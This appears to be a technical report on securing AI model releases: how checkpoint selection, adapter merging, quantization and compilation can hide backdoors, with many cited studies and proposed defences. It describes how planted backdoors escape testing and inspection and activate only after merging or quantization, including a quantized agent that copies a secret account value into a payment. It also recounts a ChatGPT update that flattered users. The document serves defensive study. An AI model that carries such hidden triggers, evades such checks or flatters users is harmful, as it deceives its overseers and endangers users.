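Selection cannot add something that no candidate has. A backdoor that responds to one particular word needs a specific pattern of weights, which ordinary training is extremely unlikely to produce by accident. Choosing one of ten candidates supplies only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, whereas singling out one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes nearly 17. But if poisoned data has already given one candidate a backdoor, someone who knows which one can get it released without editing its weights.

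Checking a digest or signature cannot detect this kind of selection. The approved training produced the chosen checkpoint, its digest is the same as when the training program saved it, and a signature on it would be valid. Evidence of selection can come only from comparing the checkpoint with the rejected candidates.

### Private testing before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns these votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish the rating of only one. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, for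 a total of 43.

To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company that employs several of them. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both final candidates by the company's internal measures, received 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped and that any developer could test several variants. It also objected that the paper's simulation used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The simulation's results are hard to rely on, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

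*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, distinguishes lucky scores from real differences between variants and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about inflated ratings, but it doesn't address hidden traits, which are real differences that more votes don't remove.

The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the main issue, that companies could pick one variant out of dozens and leave the other scores unpublished. Without those scores, outsiders cannot tell how much selection there was. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants give a developer as many chances of a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones would. The number depends on how similar the variants are, which only the developer can measure.

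The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, but a rating from private testing remains preliminary until enough users have voted after the release. A developer that offers a model early through Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta offered through Arena in 2025 differed from the one it released. Meta had 27 variants to choose from, but that is not evidence that anyone there chose for a hidden purpose.

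### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI often builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

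The candidate did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the candidate because of the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, adds that OpenAI narrowed many candidates to the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. Users who tested them preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic.

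Choosing the candidate that users liked best could produce a flattering model even if nobody at OpenAI had a covert reason to want one, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. Neither version suggests that anyone there had such a reason.

### A procedure that limits the choice

The developer should write down the selection rule before anyone sees a score. It should state which checkpoints are eligible, which tests count and by how much, what safety results a candidate must reach, and how small a difference counts as a tie. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results can propose whichever weighting makes a favoured candidate win. If the developer gives an auditor the rule's digest at the time, the auditor can later confirm that nobody has changed the text. Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution, fixing each prediction and how they would interpret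 the result before running the experiment.

A log should cover every candidate, including those not chosen. The training program should write each entry when it saves the checkpoint, so that the person choosing cannot leave one out. Each entry should record the digest, seed, data mix and reward settings, with all scores added later. Keeping the weights too lets an auditor test for a trait that nobody had thought of at the time. For the 140 GB example release, 27 candidates would take 3,780 GB, which is affordable for a company that trains models of this size. Singh and colleagues recommend similar openness on Arena, where every variant's score would be public and each developer could test perhaps three variants at a time.

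The developer can break ties with a public lottery. It first publishes a numbered list of the tied candidates' digests, then picks one using a random number that it cannot influence and anyone can check, such as the result of a state lottery on a date fixed in advance. The expected level of any hidden trait is then the average across the tied group. This removes the developer's influence over the pick, but with ten candidates there is still a one-in-ten chance of picking the candidate with the most of that trait.

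Someone still has to apply the rule and decide which candidates are tied. To prevent favouritism, a second reviewer should repeat this step with the candidates under random code names. But a candidate's behaviour can reveal its identity. Chang and colleagues could match a model to its pretraining run with 98% accuracy from its responses to 50 prompts. The reviewer should therefore work from summary scores, not individual answers.

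Before release, testers should also check the winner for traits the rule doesn't cover, such as sycophancy, political slant or favouritism towards a company. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable method. Testers ask two models the same questions, compare two samples from a single model to measure how much difference chance alone produces, and set the largest acceptable difference in advance. Here, the other tied candidates serve as the baseline.

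One unusual result is weak evidence of intent, because some candidate always has the highest value. A series of releases is more informative. If the choice had nothing to do with a given trait, the chance that a developer would choose the highest of ten candidates three times in a row is one in a thousand. Auditors can look for such a pattern only in traits they think to measure, and only if the developer has kept the rejected candidates.

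Choosing at random among tied candidates slightly lowers expected performance. If the true scores of ten tied candidates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, choosing the top scorer beats a random pick by only about 0.3 points on average.

The loss of expert judgement is more serious. In the GPT-4o case, the testers' unease was a better guide than the scores, and OpenAI would have released the same model under a rule based only on the scores. It has since committed to blocking launches over such qualitative warnings, even when its metrics look good. A written rule can let experts veto a candidate and log their reasons, with the choice among the rest still made by the lottery.

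Vetoes need a limit, since an expert who can veto nine of ten candidates can choose the winner. With a single veto, an expert who secretly wants more of some trait can remove the lowest candidate, which raises the lottery's expected result by 1.54 / 9 = 0.17 standard deviations. Two vetoes can raise it by 0.32, far less than the 1.54 an expert could gain by choosing freely. If the experts object to more candidates than the limit allows, the developer should train new ones instead of releasing whichever is left.

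## Merging adapters and checkpoints after training

After the developer chooses a checkpoint, a merge script is often the next program to write a full set of weights. The merged files have new digests, so the developer can't compare them directly with the files from training. Instead, someone else can repeat the merge from the same inputs and compare the two results.

### What an adapter adds to a matrix

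*LoRA* (2021) introduced the most popular kind of adapter, and its name is short for low-rank adaptation. Training leaves the original matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by an AI company, writes the adapted matrix as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

r is the rank, and α is a fixed number that sets the adapter's strength. In the example release, B and A each contain 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, for a total of 262,144, which is 1/256 as many as W contains. At that ratio, an adapter covering the whole model would take up about 0.55 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model.

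With r = 16, the product BA is a sum of 16 rank-one edits. If α = 32, the merge multiplies this sum by α/r = 2 before adding it to the base weights. The value of α is usually stored in a configuration file beside the adapter, so changing it from 32 to 64 before the merge doubles the update without altering A or B.

A small adapter file can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Thinking Machines trained models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, and found that training even a rank-1 adapter worked as well as training all the weights. They estimate that one such run supplies at most about 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million parameters to store it in.

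Adapters take few resources to train and are easy to store and move. *LoRA* reports that for GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A server can also hold many adapters beside one copy of the main weights. Merging gives up this flexibility but makes the model faster, because it no longer has to compute the adapter's contribution separately for every input.

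After the merge, the new weight files contain only W′, not A or B, and they don't show how many adapters went in. Many different pairs of W and BA add up to the same W′, so nobody can separate the two without W. Someone who still has W can subtract it from W′ to recover the adapter's contribution, apart from rounding, and the structure of that difference gives clues to what went in. The developer should therefore keep the unmerged weights and every adapter.

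### Why teams average checkpoints

Near the end of training, a model's scores rise and fall between checkpoints even though its overall ability hardly changes. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on training an image generator, attributes this to small variations in the data seen at each step. Averaging nearby checkpoints smooths out their effect. The released base version of the language model A.X K2 is an average of its last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the average was consistently stronger than any of the six.

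Averaging doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged checkpoints, found that each involved trade-offs, and kept an unmerged checkpoint as its main base model.

Teams also merge checkpoints that have learned different skills. In *Occamy-1.0*, the Accio Team (2026) averaged two versions of a model, one trained for long tasks and the other on a broader range of shorter ones. The averaged model beat both originals on a test of workflow automation. On a test of open-ended agent tasks it scored 48.28, between their scores of 50.76 and 45.29.

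A common formula for such merges starts from the checkpoint that all the versions share:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

Each τ is the difference between one version's weights and the shared starting weights, and λ is a coefficient the team chooses. Setting λ = 1/N gives the plain average of the N versions, while λ = 1 adds every difference at full strength. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a merge of four skills in which general accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points at λ = 0.25 and fell by 9.0 points at λ = 1. Both merges used the same input files, so a record that lists only the inputs isn't enough to identify the resulting model.

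Merging also adds to the options that a written selection rule is meant to limit. Ten checkpoints allow 1,013 equal-weight averages of two or more, and varying the coefficients allows many more. The rule should therefore also fix the merge recipe, or at least list the recipes the team will try. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), a comparison of averaging methods, recommends recording every number of checkpoints tried, the tie-breaking rule and the data set aside for selection.

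### Repeating the merge

To make a merge repeatable, the developer has to settle and record five things before running it.

| Record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of every input, including each adapter's configuration file | The script reads last week's adapter or an altered α |
| Merging method, coefficients and any random seed | The same inputs produce a different model |
| Exact version of the merge software and its libraries, and the type of processor | The additions happen in a different order |
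| Number format of the inputs, the arithmetic and the output | The results round differently |
| Order and layout of the matrices in the output files | Identical weights have different digests |

The seed matters because some methods are partly random. DARE, for example, drops a share of the entries in each τ at random and scales up the rest. It is one of four methods that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*.

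A second party then repeats the merge on its own machine and compares digests. It should take the input digests from the log that the training program wrote, since the person who ran the first merge could supply altered inputs along with matching digests. It also needs its own trusted copy of the merge software, because if both parties run the same tampered program, they will get the same tampered weights and matching digests.

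The Accio Team published a smaller version of this check. Its merge script averaged the weights at 32 bits and converted the result back to the parents' format. The team then independently recalculated a sample of the matrices and required them to match the stored files exactly. This is a good test for software errors, which tend to affect many matrices, but it can miss a deliberate change to one. If a model has 500 matrices and the checker recalculates 50, there is a 90% chance of missing a single altered matrix. Repeating the whole merge takes little time or computation. At 1 GB a second, reading the example release's 140 GB takes less than three minutes.

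Exact agreement takes care because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. In the example release, each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products, and different processors or library versions may add them in different orders.

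Doing the arithmetic at 32 bits and rounding once at the end removes most of these differences. If two machines' 32-bit results all differ by one unit in the last place, about one entry in 65,536 will still differ after rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. That is roughly 1,000 entries in an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, and a single one is enough to change the file's digest. The two parties should therefore agree on the processor type, the library versions and the order of addition, then test them on one matrix before the real merge.

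Accepting a near match would be easier but riskier. One step in bfloat16 is between 0.4% and 0.8% of an entry's value, so letting every entry differ by one step would permit a change of about that size to the whole matrix. An edit of 0.54% was enough for one of the backdoors described earlier. If the digests differ, the parties should find out why before they approve the result.

### Harmful adapters that pass the check

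Matching digests prove that the merge followed the recorded recipe. If someone added an undeclared adapter, the repeated merge leaves it out and the digests differ. If someone replaced a declared adapter after training, its digest no longer matches the one in the training log. But if the adapter was already harmful when the training program saved it or an outside supplier delivered it, both parties will merge it and get matching digests.

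In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that one malicious model can pass its backdoor on to a merged model that otherwise remains useful. Testing each part before the merge may not catch this, because an attacker can train an adapter to behave well in tests at full precision and badly in use.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, altered adapters for moderating content, judging the tone of financial news, and choosing which software function to call. They meant the altered moderation adapter to approve one category of prohibited request, but only after the main model was quantized. At full precision, it wrongly approved 7.33% of those requests, the same as the ordinary adapter. With each of five quantization methods, it approved between 47.67% and 94%, while the ordinary adapter never exceeded 10%. The two adapter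 files also looked alike, with norms of 14.82 and 14.85.

In those tests the adapter stayed separate from the quantized model. The example release merges the adapter first and quantizes afterwards, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

| Task | Average share of targeted requests decided wrongly, adapter kept separate | Adapter merged before quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 75.3% | 53.8% |
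| Financial tone | 98.5% | 42.7% |
| Function calling | 94.4% | 62.6% |

Individual rates varied widely around the averages. For function calling after a merge, the rate was 1.6% with one quantization method and 98.4% with another. The researchers had trained these adapters for unmerged use, so an attacker who expected a merge might do better.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested a defence in which the tester asks the same questions before and after quantization and counts the decisions that change from right to wrong. This check rejected the altered adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and the ordinary ones in 0% to 4%. It depends on the test including enough questions of the affected kind. For moderation, the check allowed up to 12.5% of decisions in a group to go wrong. If only a tenth of the prohibited requests in a test belonged to the targeted category, even a 94% failure rate on those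 would add only about 9 percentage points to the failure rate for all prohibited requests, and the adapter would pass.

### Harmless parts that combine into a harmful model

A merge can also produce harmful behaviour that its parts don't show on their own. Li, Zhang and colleagues altered pairs of models from three families so that merging each pair would weaken safety training. They measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 520 harmful requests.

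| Harmful answers, original → altered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
| Second model alone | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
| The two merged | 1.9% → 71.9% | 3.1% → 81.0% | 24.0% → 85.4% |

The paper describes the altered parts as about as safe as the originals, which is fair for the Mistral pair but not for the Llama 2 pair. An ordinary safety test would have shown that both Llama 2 models had become much less safe. The Mistral parts lost ability instead, and one fell from 64.1% to 48.1% on a broad knowledge test. A careful tester would have had some warning in each case. The merged models were much easier to catch because they answered harmful requests without any trigger.

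The coefficient again mattered for the altered Llama 3 merge, which gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests at 0.4 and about 81% at full strength. Safety results for a merge at one coefficient therefore don't carry over to another, even when every input is the same.

In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed to alter only one of the models in a merge, without knowing which others it would be merged with. They worked with three models of 8 to 9 billion weights. On its own, each altered model refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger phrase. After a merge with one or two ordinary models from the same family, it answered 86% to 96% of the requests that contained the trigger. The researchers think this happens because the altered weights lie just inside the region where the model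 behaves safely, and merging shifts them out of it.

Testing the parts could not have revealed this backdoor, and testing the merged model might not either. A tester could notice that the merged Llama models answered 8% to 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for ordinary merges, but the merged Qwen models answered none without it.

Chen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines individual requests for signs of a trigger. It scored 50% to 57% on the altered models alone, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 94% to 100% on the merged ones. It is more useful for monitoring a model in service than for approving a release, because it can't detect a trigger until somebody sends it.

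The merged model therefore needs its own full safety evaluation, even if its parts scored well and a second party reproduced the merge exactly. That evaluation can miss a trigger, so the developer should also restrict which adapters and checkpoints may be merged. An adapter from the developer's own logged training run has a record of its data and settings that a reviewer can examine. A file downloaded from a public platform often has no such record, and its digest shows only that everyone merged the same file.

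## Quantization and format conversion

Quantization after approval shrinks the example release from 140 GB to about 40 GB. It changes nearly every weight slightly, and together these changes can alter the model's behaviour, either by accident or by design.

### Rounding to a grid

A simple quantizer has a step s and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Quantization with a step of 0.1 rounds every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.1. A tiny model with two weights could multiply each of its two inputs by a different weight and add the results.

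| | Weights | Output for the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.06, 0.14) | 0.06 − 0.14 = −0.08 |
| Model B | (0.14, 0.06) | 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08 |
| Quantized version of both | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

Suppose each model refuses a request when its output is positive. Model B refuses this request, but its quantized version doesn't. A tester who examined only the unquantized model B would record a refusal that users never get. No quantizer with this grid could avoid the problem, because A and B give different results and their shared quantized version can't match both.

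The models that round to (0.1, 0.1) form a square, from 0.05 to 0.15 in each direction. For a real model, the square becomes a box with one dimension per weight. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that models in the same box can behave differently. They pick a weight that affects the output for some input and move it within its rounding interval, which changes the output but leaves the quantized version the same.

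The source checkpoint in the example release has 1.12 trillion bits and its 4-bit version has about 320 billion, so on average at least 2^(800 billion) possible sources quantize to the same 4-bit version. An attacker needs only one source that passes the tests but quantizes to a harmful model.

Rounding also changes the weights more than many deliberate edits do. Suppose a group of weights has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a largest magnitude of 0.05. Sixteen evenly spaced values from −0.05 to 0.05 are 0.0067 apart, so the typical rounding error is 0.0067/√12, or 0.0019. Quantization then changes the matrix by about 10% of its norm, compared with 0.54% for one of the backdoor edits described earlier. A checker who measures only the overall distance between the source and quantized weights could easily miss such an edit. To catch it, the checker has to confirm that each weight was rounded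 to the value the scheme prescribes.

### The common schemes

Real quantizers divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. They differ mainly in how they choose the scales and the rounded values.

| Scheme | How it works |
|---|---|
| LLM.int8 | Rounds most weights to 8 bits and keeps unusually large values at 16 |
| NF4 | Rounds each weight to one of 16 fixed values, which are closest together near zero, where most weights lie |
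| GPTQ | Runs sample text through the model and adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error |
| AWQ | Uses sample text to set the scales, then rounds each weight independently |
| GGUF k-quants | Search for the scales that give each group the smallest rounding error, at 2 to 6 bits |
| GGUF i-quants | Use sample text to keep the model's internal activity close to the original |

GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs that run models on ordinary computers. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face and over 100 million downloads through popular programs.

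With LLM.int8 and NF4, users often download the 16-bit files and let their own software round the weights while loading them. This leaves no quantized file whose digest anyone could check. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) served an altered agent with 9 billion weights from two endpoints that read identical files and differed only in a loading setting. The agent behaved normally at 16 bits but carried out the planted action on every attempt under NF4. Evaluators therefore need to test the files with the setting that will be used to load them.

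### Weaker safety without an attacker

Ordinary quantization can undo some of a model's safety training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality changed by no more than about two points. Seven of the ten were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points, yet the quality score rose by 8 points. A developer who ran only quality tests would probably have approved this version.

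None of the ten was a GGUF version with 4 or more bits, although one 4-bit version failed the study's broader checks. The AI models that judged the answers could have made errors, but a second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the 11,470 answers it reviewed. Its judgments didn't change the result for any of the ten.

A quantization scheme's name doesn't predict how much damage it does. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of a set of harmful prompts at full precision. AWQ, GPTQ and LLM.int8 each changed that figure by less than one percentage point. SmoothQuant made almost all of the output invalid, which any test would reveal.

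### Behaviour planted to appear after quantization

Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can deliberately make a model's behavior change when it is quantized. They altered StarCoder-3b, a model that writes computer code. At full precision, 82.6% of the altered model's code completions were free of the security flaws they tested for, compared with 70.5% for the original, so a buyer comparing the two checkpoints would have preferred the altered one. After LLM.int8 quantization, only 2.8% of the altered model's completions were free of those flaws.

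Later studies extended this to more schemes and to other kinds of behaviour.

| Study | Model and scheme | Measure | Altered source | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | StarCoder-3b, LLM.int8 | Code without the tested flaws | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b, FP4 (another 4-bit scheme) | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.13% | 74.7% |
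| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, nine k-quant formats | Code without the tested flaws | 100% | 11.3% to 44.4% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit k-quant | Harmful requests fulfilled | 8.0% | 93.7% |
| Dardini and colleagues, 2026 | M2M100-1.2B, NF4 | "Friend" and "foe" terms swapped | 0% | 85.02% |
| Liu and Yan, 2026 | Six agent models, worst of three schemes | Planted action when the trigger appears | 0% | 76% to 100% |

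The 2024 study covered only schemes with fixed rounding rules, so it didn't show whether more complicated ones would offer protection. The 2025 study found that k-quants don't. One altered Llama model produced insecure code after conversion to each of the nine formats. At full precision, it scored 65.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.9% for the original. The method worked less well on GPTQ. A Qwen2.5-1.5B model altered to mention a brand did so in 40.2% of answers with a k-quant but 1.1% with GPTQ.

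*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF i-quants. It exploited outliers, which are very large weights. A single outlier can make a quantization scheme round the weights around it to zero. Suppose a grid has seven steps on either side of zero and must cover the largest weight in a group. If that weight is 0.07, the step is 0.01. If it is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and every weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude becomes zero. An inspector could look for groups in which quantization sets nearly every weight to zero. Ordinary models have outliers too, so such a group would only be a reason to look more closely.

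An attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know which quantization scheme users will choose. Dardini and colleagues altered two English-to-Ukrainian translation models so that they swapped "friend" and "foe" in military messages after 8-bit quantization. With NF4, a 4-bit scheme, the swap rate fell from 83.99% to 46.33% for one model and from 86.44% to 5.46% for the other. Two other 4-bit schemes reduced the first model's rate to 5.12%, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether the behaviour survives. These figures come from single runs on models with about a billion weights, and the use of artificial messages may have made the swap easier to learn.

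Changing the quantization scheme is an unreliable defence. Liu and Yan's altered agents showed the planted behaviour under LLM.int8, NF4 and FP4, and each scheme made the attack most effective for at least three of the 18 combinations of model and task. In a small extra test, the behaviour also appeared in 87% of cases under AWQ, but never under GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight independently, so the researchers could predict the result. GPTQ adjusts how it rounds each weight based on the errors it made on others, which moved the quantized model away from the harmful version.

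For agents, the consequences can be more serious than a bad answer. In a simulated banking task, a quantized agent copied an account value from a memo into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts for each secret tested. At full precision, it did so in none of 100 attempts. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed this behavior, since the statistics that Liu and Yan compared matched those of the clean model to three or four significant figures.

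Quantization alone activates most of the other behaviours in the table, so an evaluator who tests the quantized StarCoder-3b for insecure code will find the problem almost at once. The altered agents also need a particular phrase or name in the input, so tests of the quantized version can miss the backdoor if they don't include it.

*Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, reports an attack that weakens a model's safety after quantization, even when a user has fine-tuned the model for another task.

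### Behaviour that appears after compilation

Some developers also compile a model, translating it into machine code for a particular processor. The compiler may combine or reorder calculations for speed. As with a merge, changing the order slightly changes the rounded results.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured these differences for three image classifiers with three standard compilers. The largest difference was about a millionth, and no predictions changed on 100 ordinary inputs. A shift this small can change an answer only when the two highest scores are almost tied, as with the compression threshold described earlier.

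The team then altered six image classifiers so that the tiny differences caused by compilation would activate a backdoor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 96% of the time, while predictions on ordinary images matched the uncompiled model's more than 99.9% of the time. The method also worked on two small language models that classify text.

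A test on one machine may not reveal a backdoor that works on another. One altered classifier responded to the trigger in 99.79% of cases with its target compiler and processor, but only at the rate expected from guessing with five other compiler and processor combinations. Further training reduced the trigger's success rate on three classifiers from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above the rate for clean models.

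Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular image models for patterns that change a prediction after compilation, and found them in 31. Nobody had planted these patterns, and they covered a large part of the image. This is good evidence that compilation can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit those 31 models in practice.

### Defences and what they cost

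One simple defence adds small random numbers to the weights before quantization, so that many of them no longer round to the values that produce the harmful model. In the 2024 study, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from Phi-2 after LLM.int8 quantization from 18.5% to 97.5%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.0001 raised the share to only 32.6%, while increasing it to 0.01 cut the model's full-precision score on a set of coding problems from 48.7% to 9.8%.

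The right amount of noise varies between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 2025 study found that 0.0001 was enough and that 0.001 already caused noticeable harm. Defenders who don't know what behaviour to look for can't easily tell when they have added enough. Noise also makes the conversion harder to repeat, unless the developer records the random seed.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, November 2026) introduced a defence that doesn't require knowing the attack. The method runs 50 ordinary prompts through the quantized model and feeds each layer's inputs to the full-precision version of that layer as well. The differences between the two outputs show what rounding changed in that layer. The method then finds the main directions of those differences and adds a small low-rank correction that restores the full-precision calculation along them. The correction has the same form as an adapter, but the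 method calculates its values with a formula instead of training it.

Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with other defences against the outlier attack. QVec counteracts the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights, while QuantGuard changes whether individual weights are rounded up or down. The table gives averages over eight combinations of model, behaviour and quantization scheme.

| Defence | Attack success | MMLU score | What the defence requires |
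|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.17% | 63.40% | Nothing |
| Random noise of 0.001 | 58.67% | 62.02% | A noise level that suits the model |
| QVec | 65.58% | 62.25% | A setting normally chosen by measuring the attack |
| QuantGuard | 69.42% | 63.29% | 1,000 sample texts and an optimisation run |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 6.92% | 63.58% | 50 prompts and about 3% more memory |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.33% | 63.95% | 50 prompts and about 74% more memory |

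Against three earlier attacks, ReQOR usually brought the attack success rate below 4%, though in one setting a quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused about 11% of harmless requests. Noise and QuantGuard did about as well as ReQOR in most settings. In the same tests, QVec lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points, and another defence, FlipGuard, left attack success rates of up to 33%.

ReQOR relies on the full-precision model behaving well. If that model already has a backdoor, the correction may restore it too. The attacks in the study needed no trigger in the input. A backdoor that hardly affects the model on ordinary prompts might leave too little difference for ReQOR to find, but the study did not test one. The largest model tested had 7 billion weights.

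Each of these defences either creates new weights or adds a correction to the existing ones. The developer then has to test the repaired model, because test results from before the repair no longer apply to the version being released.

### Testing the quantized version against its source

The most dependable response is to rerun the source checkpoint's safety tests on each version that will ship, loaded as users will load it. Dardini and colleagues note that this would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments. But a set of harmful requests would not have revealed the insecure code or the swapped translations, so the tests should also include ordinary tasks that matter for the model's intended use.

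Testers should compare the source and quantized models' answers prompt by prompt, as they would when choosing between checkpoints. Suppose the source model refuses 475 of 500 harmful requests and the quantized version refuses 463. If 20 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way, refusals fell by 12, or 2.4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(20 + 8) / 500, or about 1.1 points, so the fall is statistically significant by the usual convention. If testers had only the two totals and treated them as independent, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the same fall would not be significant.

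The two tests should also use the same prompts, answer length and decoding method. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examines how mislabelled refusals, the mix of inputs in a batch, and short answers can distort such comparisons. An answer cut off after 64 tokens may end before the harmful part begins. This effect was small in a check on two models, where raising the limit to 256 tokens changed at most three labels for each model and precision. The paper also warns that a model that refuses few harmful requests at full precision can't show much of a decline in refusals.

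Comparing the quantized version with its source can't reveal harm that both share, so evaluators need to judge the quantized version's answers by the same fixed safety standard the source had to meet. They should also search for triggers in the quantized version itself, since a search at full precision would not have activated the backdoors in Liu and Yan's agents.

### Repeating the conversion

A tampered conversion program could round selected weights the wrong way or insert an edit while writing the files. To detect this, a second party can convert the same source checkpoint with its own trusted copy of the program and compare digests, much as with a merge. The second party needs the source's digest, the program's exact version, the quantization scheme and all its settings, and any random seed. For GPTQ, AWQ and i-quants, it also needs the sample texts and their order.

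Schemes with fixed rounding rules should give identical files on suitable machines. GPTQ is harder to repeat because it keeps adjusting weights before it rounds them. If the values on two machines differ by one ten-millionth and the rounding step is 0.0067, about one weight in 67,000 rounds differently. That is roughly 1,000 weights in an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, and each affects the adjustments to later weights. The two parties therefore need the same precautions as for a merge and should not accept a near match.

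Format conversion without quantization is easier to check. If the program only renames, reorders or splits matrices, a checker can read every weight from both sets of files and require exact equality. But converting between the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, can change weights. For example, a bfloat16 weight of 0.00000001 becomes zero in float16, which can't represent a number that small. The conversion record should therefore name both number formats, because they determine which changes to expect.

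If a second party repeats the conversion and gets the same digest, that shows the program converted the source model correctly, but not that the source model is safe. In the two-weight example, a correct program always converts model B to (0.1, 0.1). If those weights are harmful, the second party will produce the same harmful file. All the altered language models in the table above would pass this check, because they behave harmfully after a correct conversion.

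The quantized file's digest doesn't identify its source either, because models A and B quantize to files with the same digest. The second party should get the source's digest from the record of the approved evaluation and check the source against it before converting. Judging whether the source is trustworthy also requires its training and merge records and the tests of the quantized version.

### Which versions to test first

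A developer might offer one model in 14 versions: nine k-quant formats, GPTQ, AWQ, LLM.int8, NF4 and FP4. Suppose the automated safety tests have 10,000 prompts, the answers average 500 tokens, and a server produces 1,000 tokens a second. Testing one version takes about 1.4 hours, and testing all 14 takes about 19. If each version also runs with three compilers on two types of processor, there are 84 combinations and the total rises to about 117 hours. A large developer can run all these tests, but it can't ask experts to spend weeks probing every combination.

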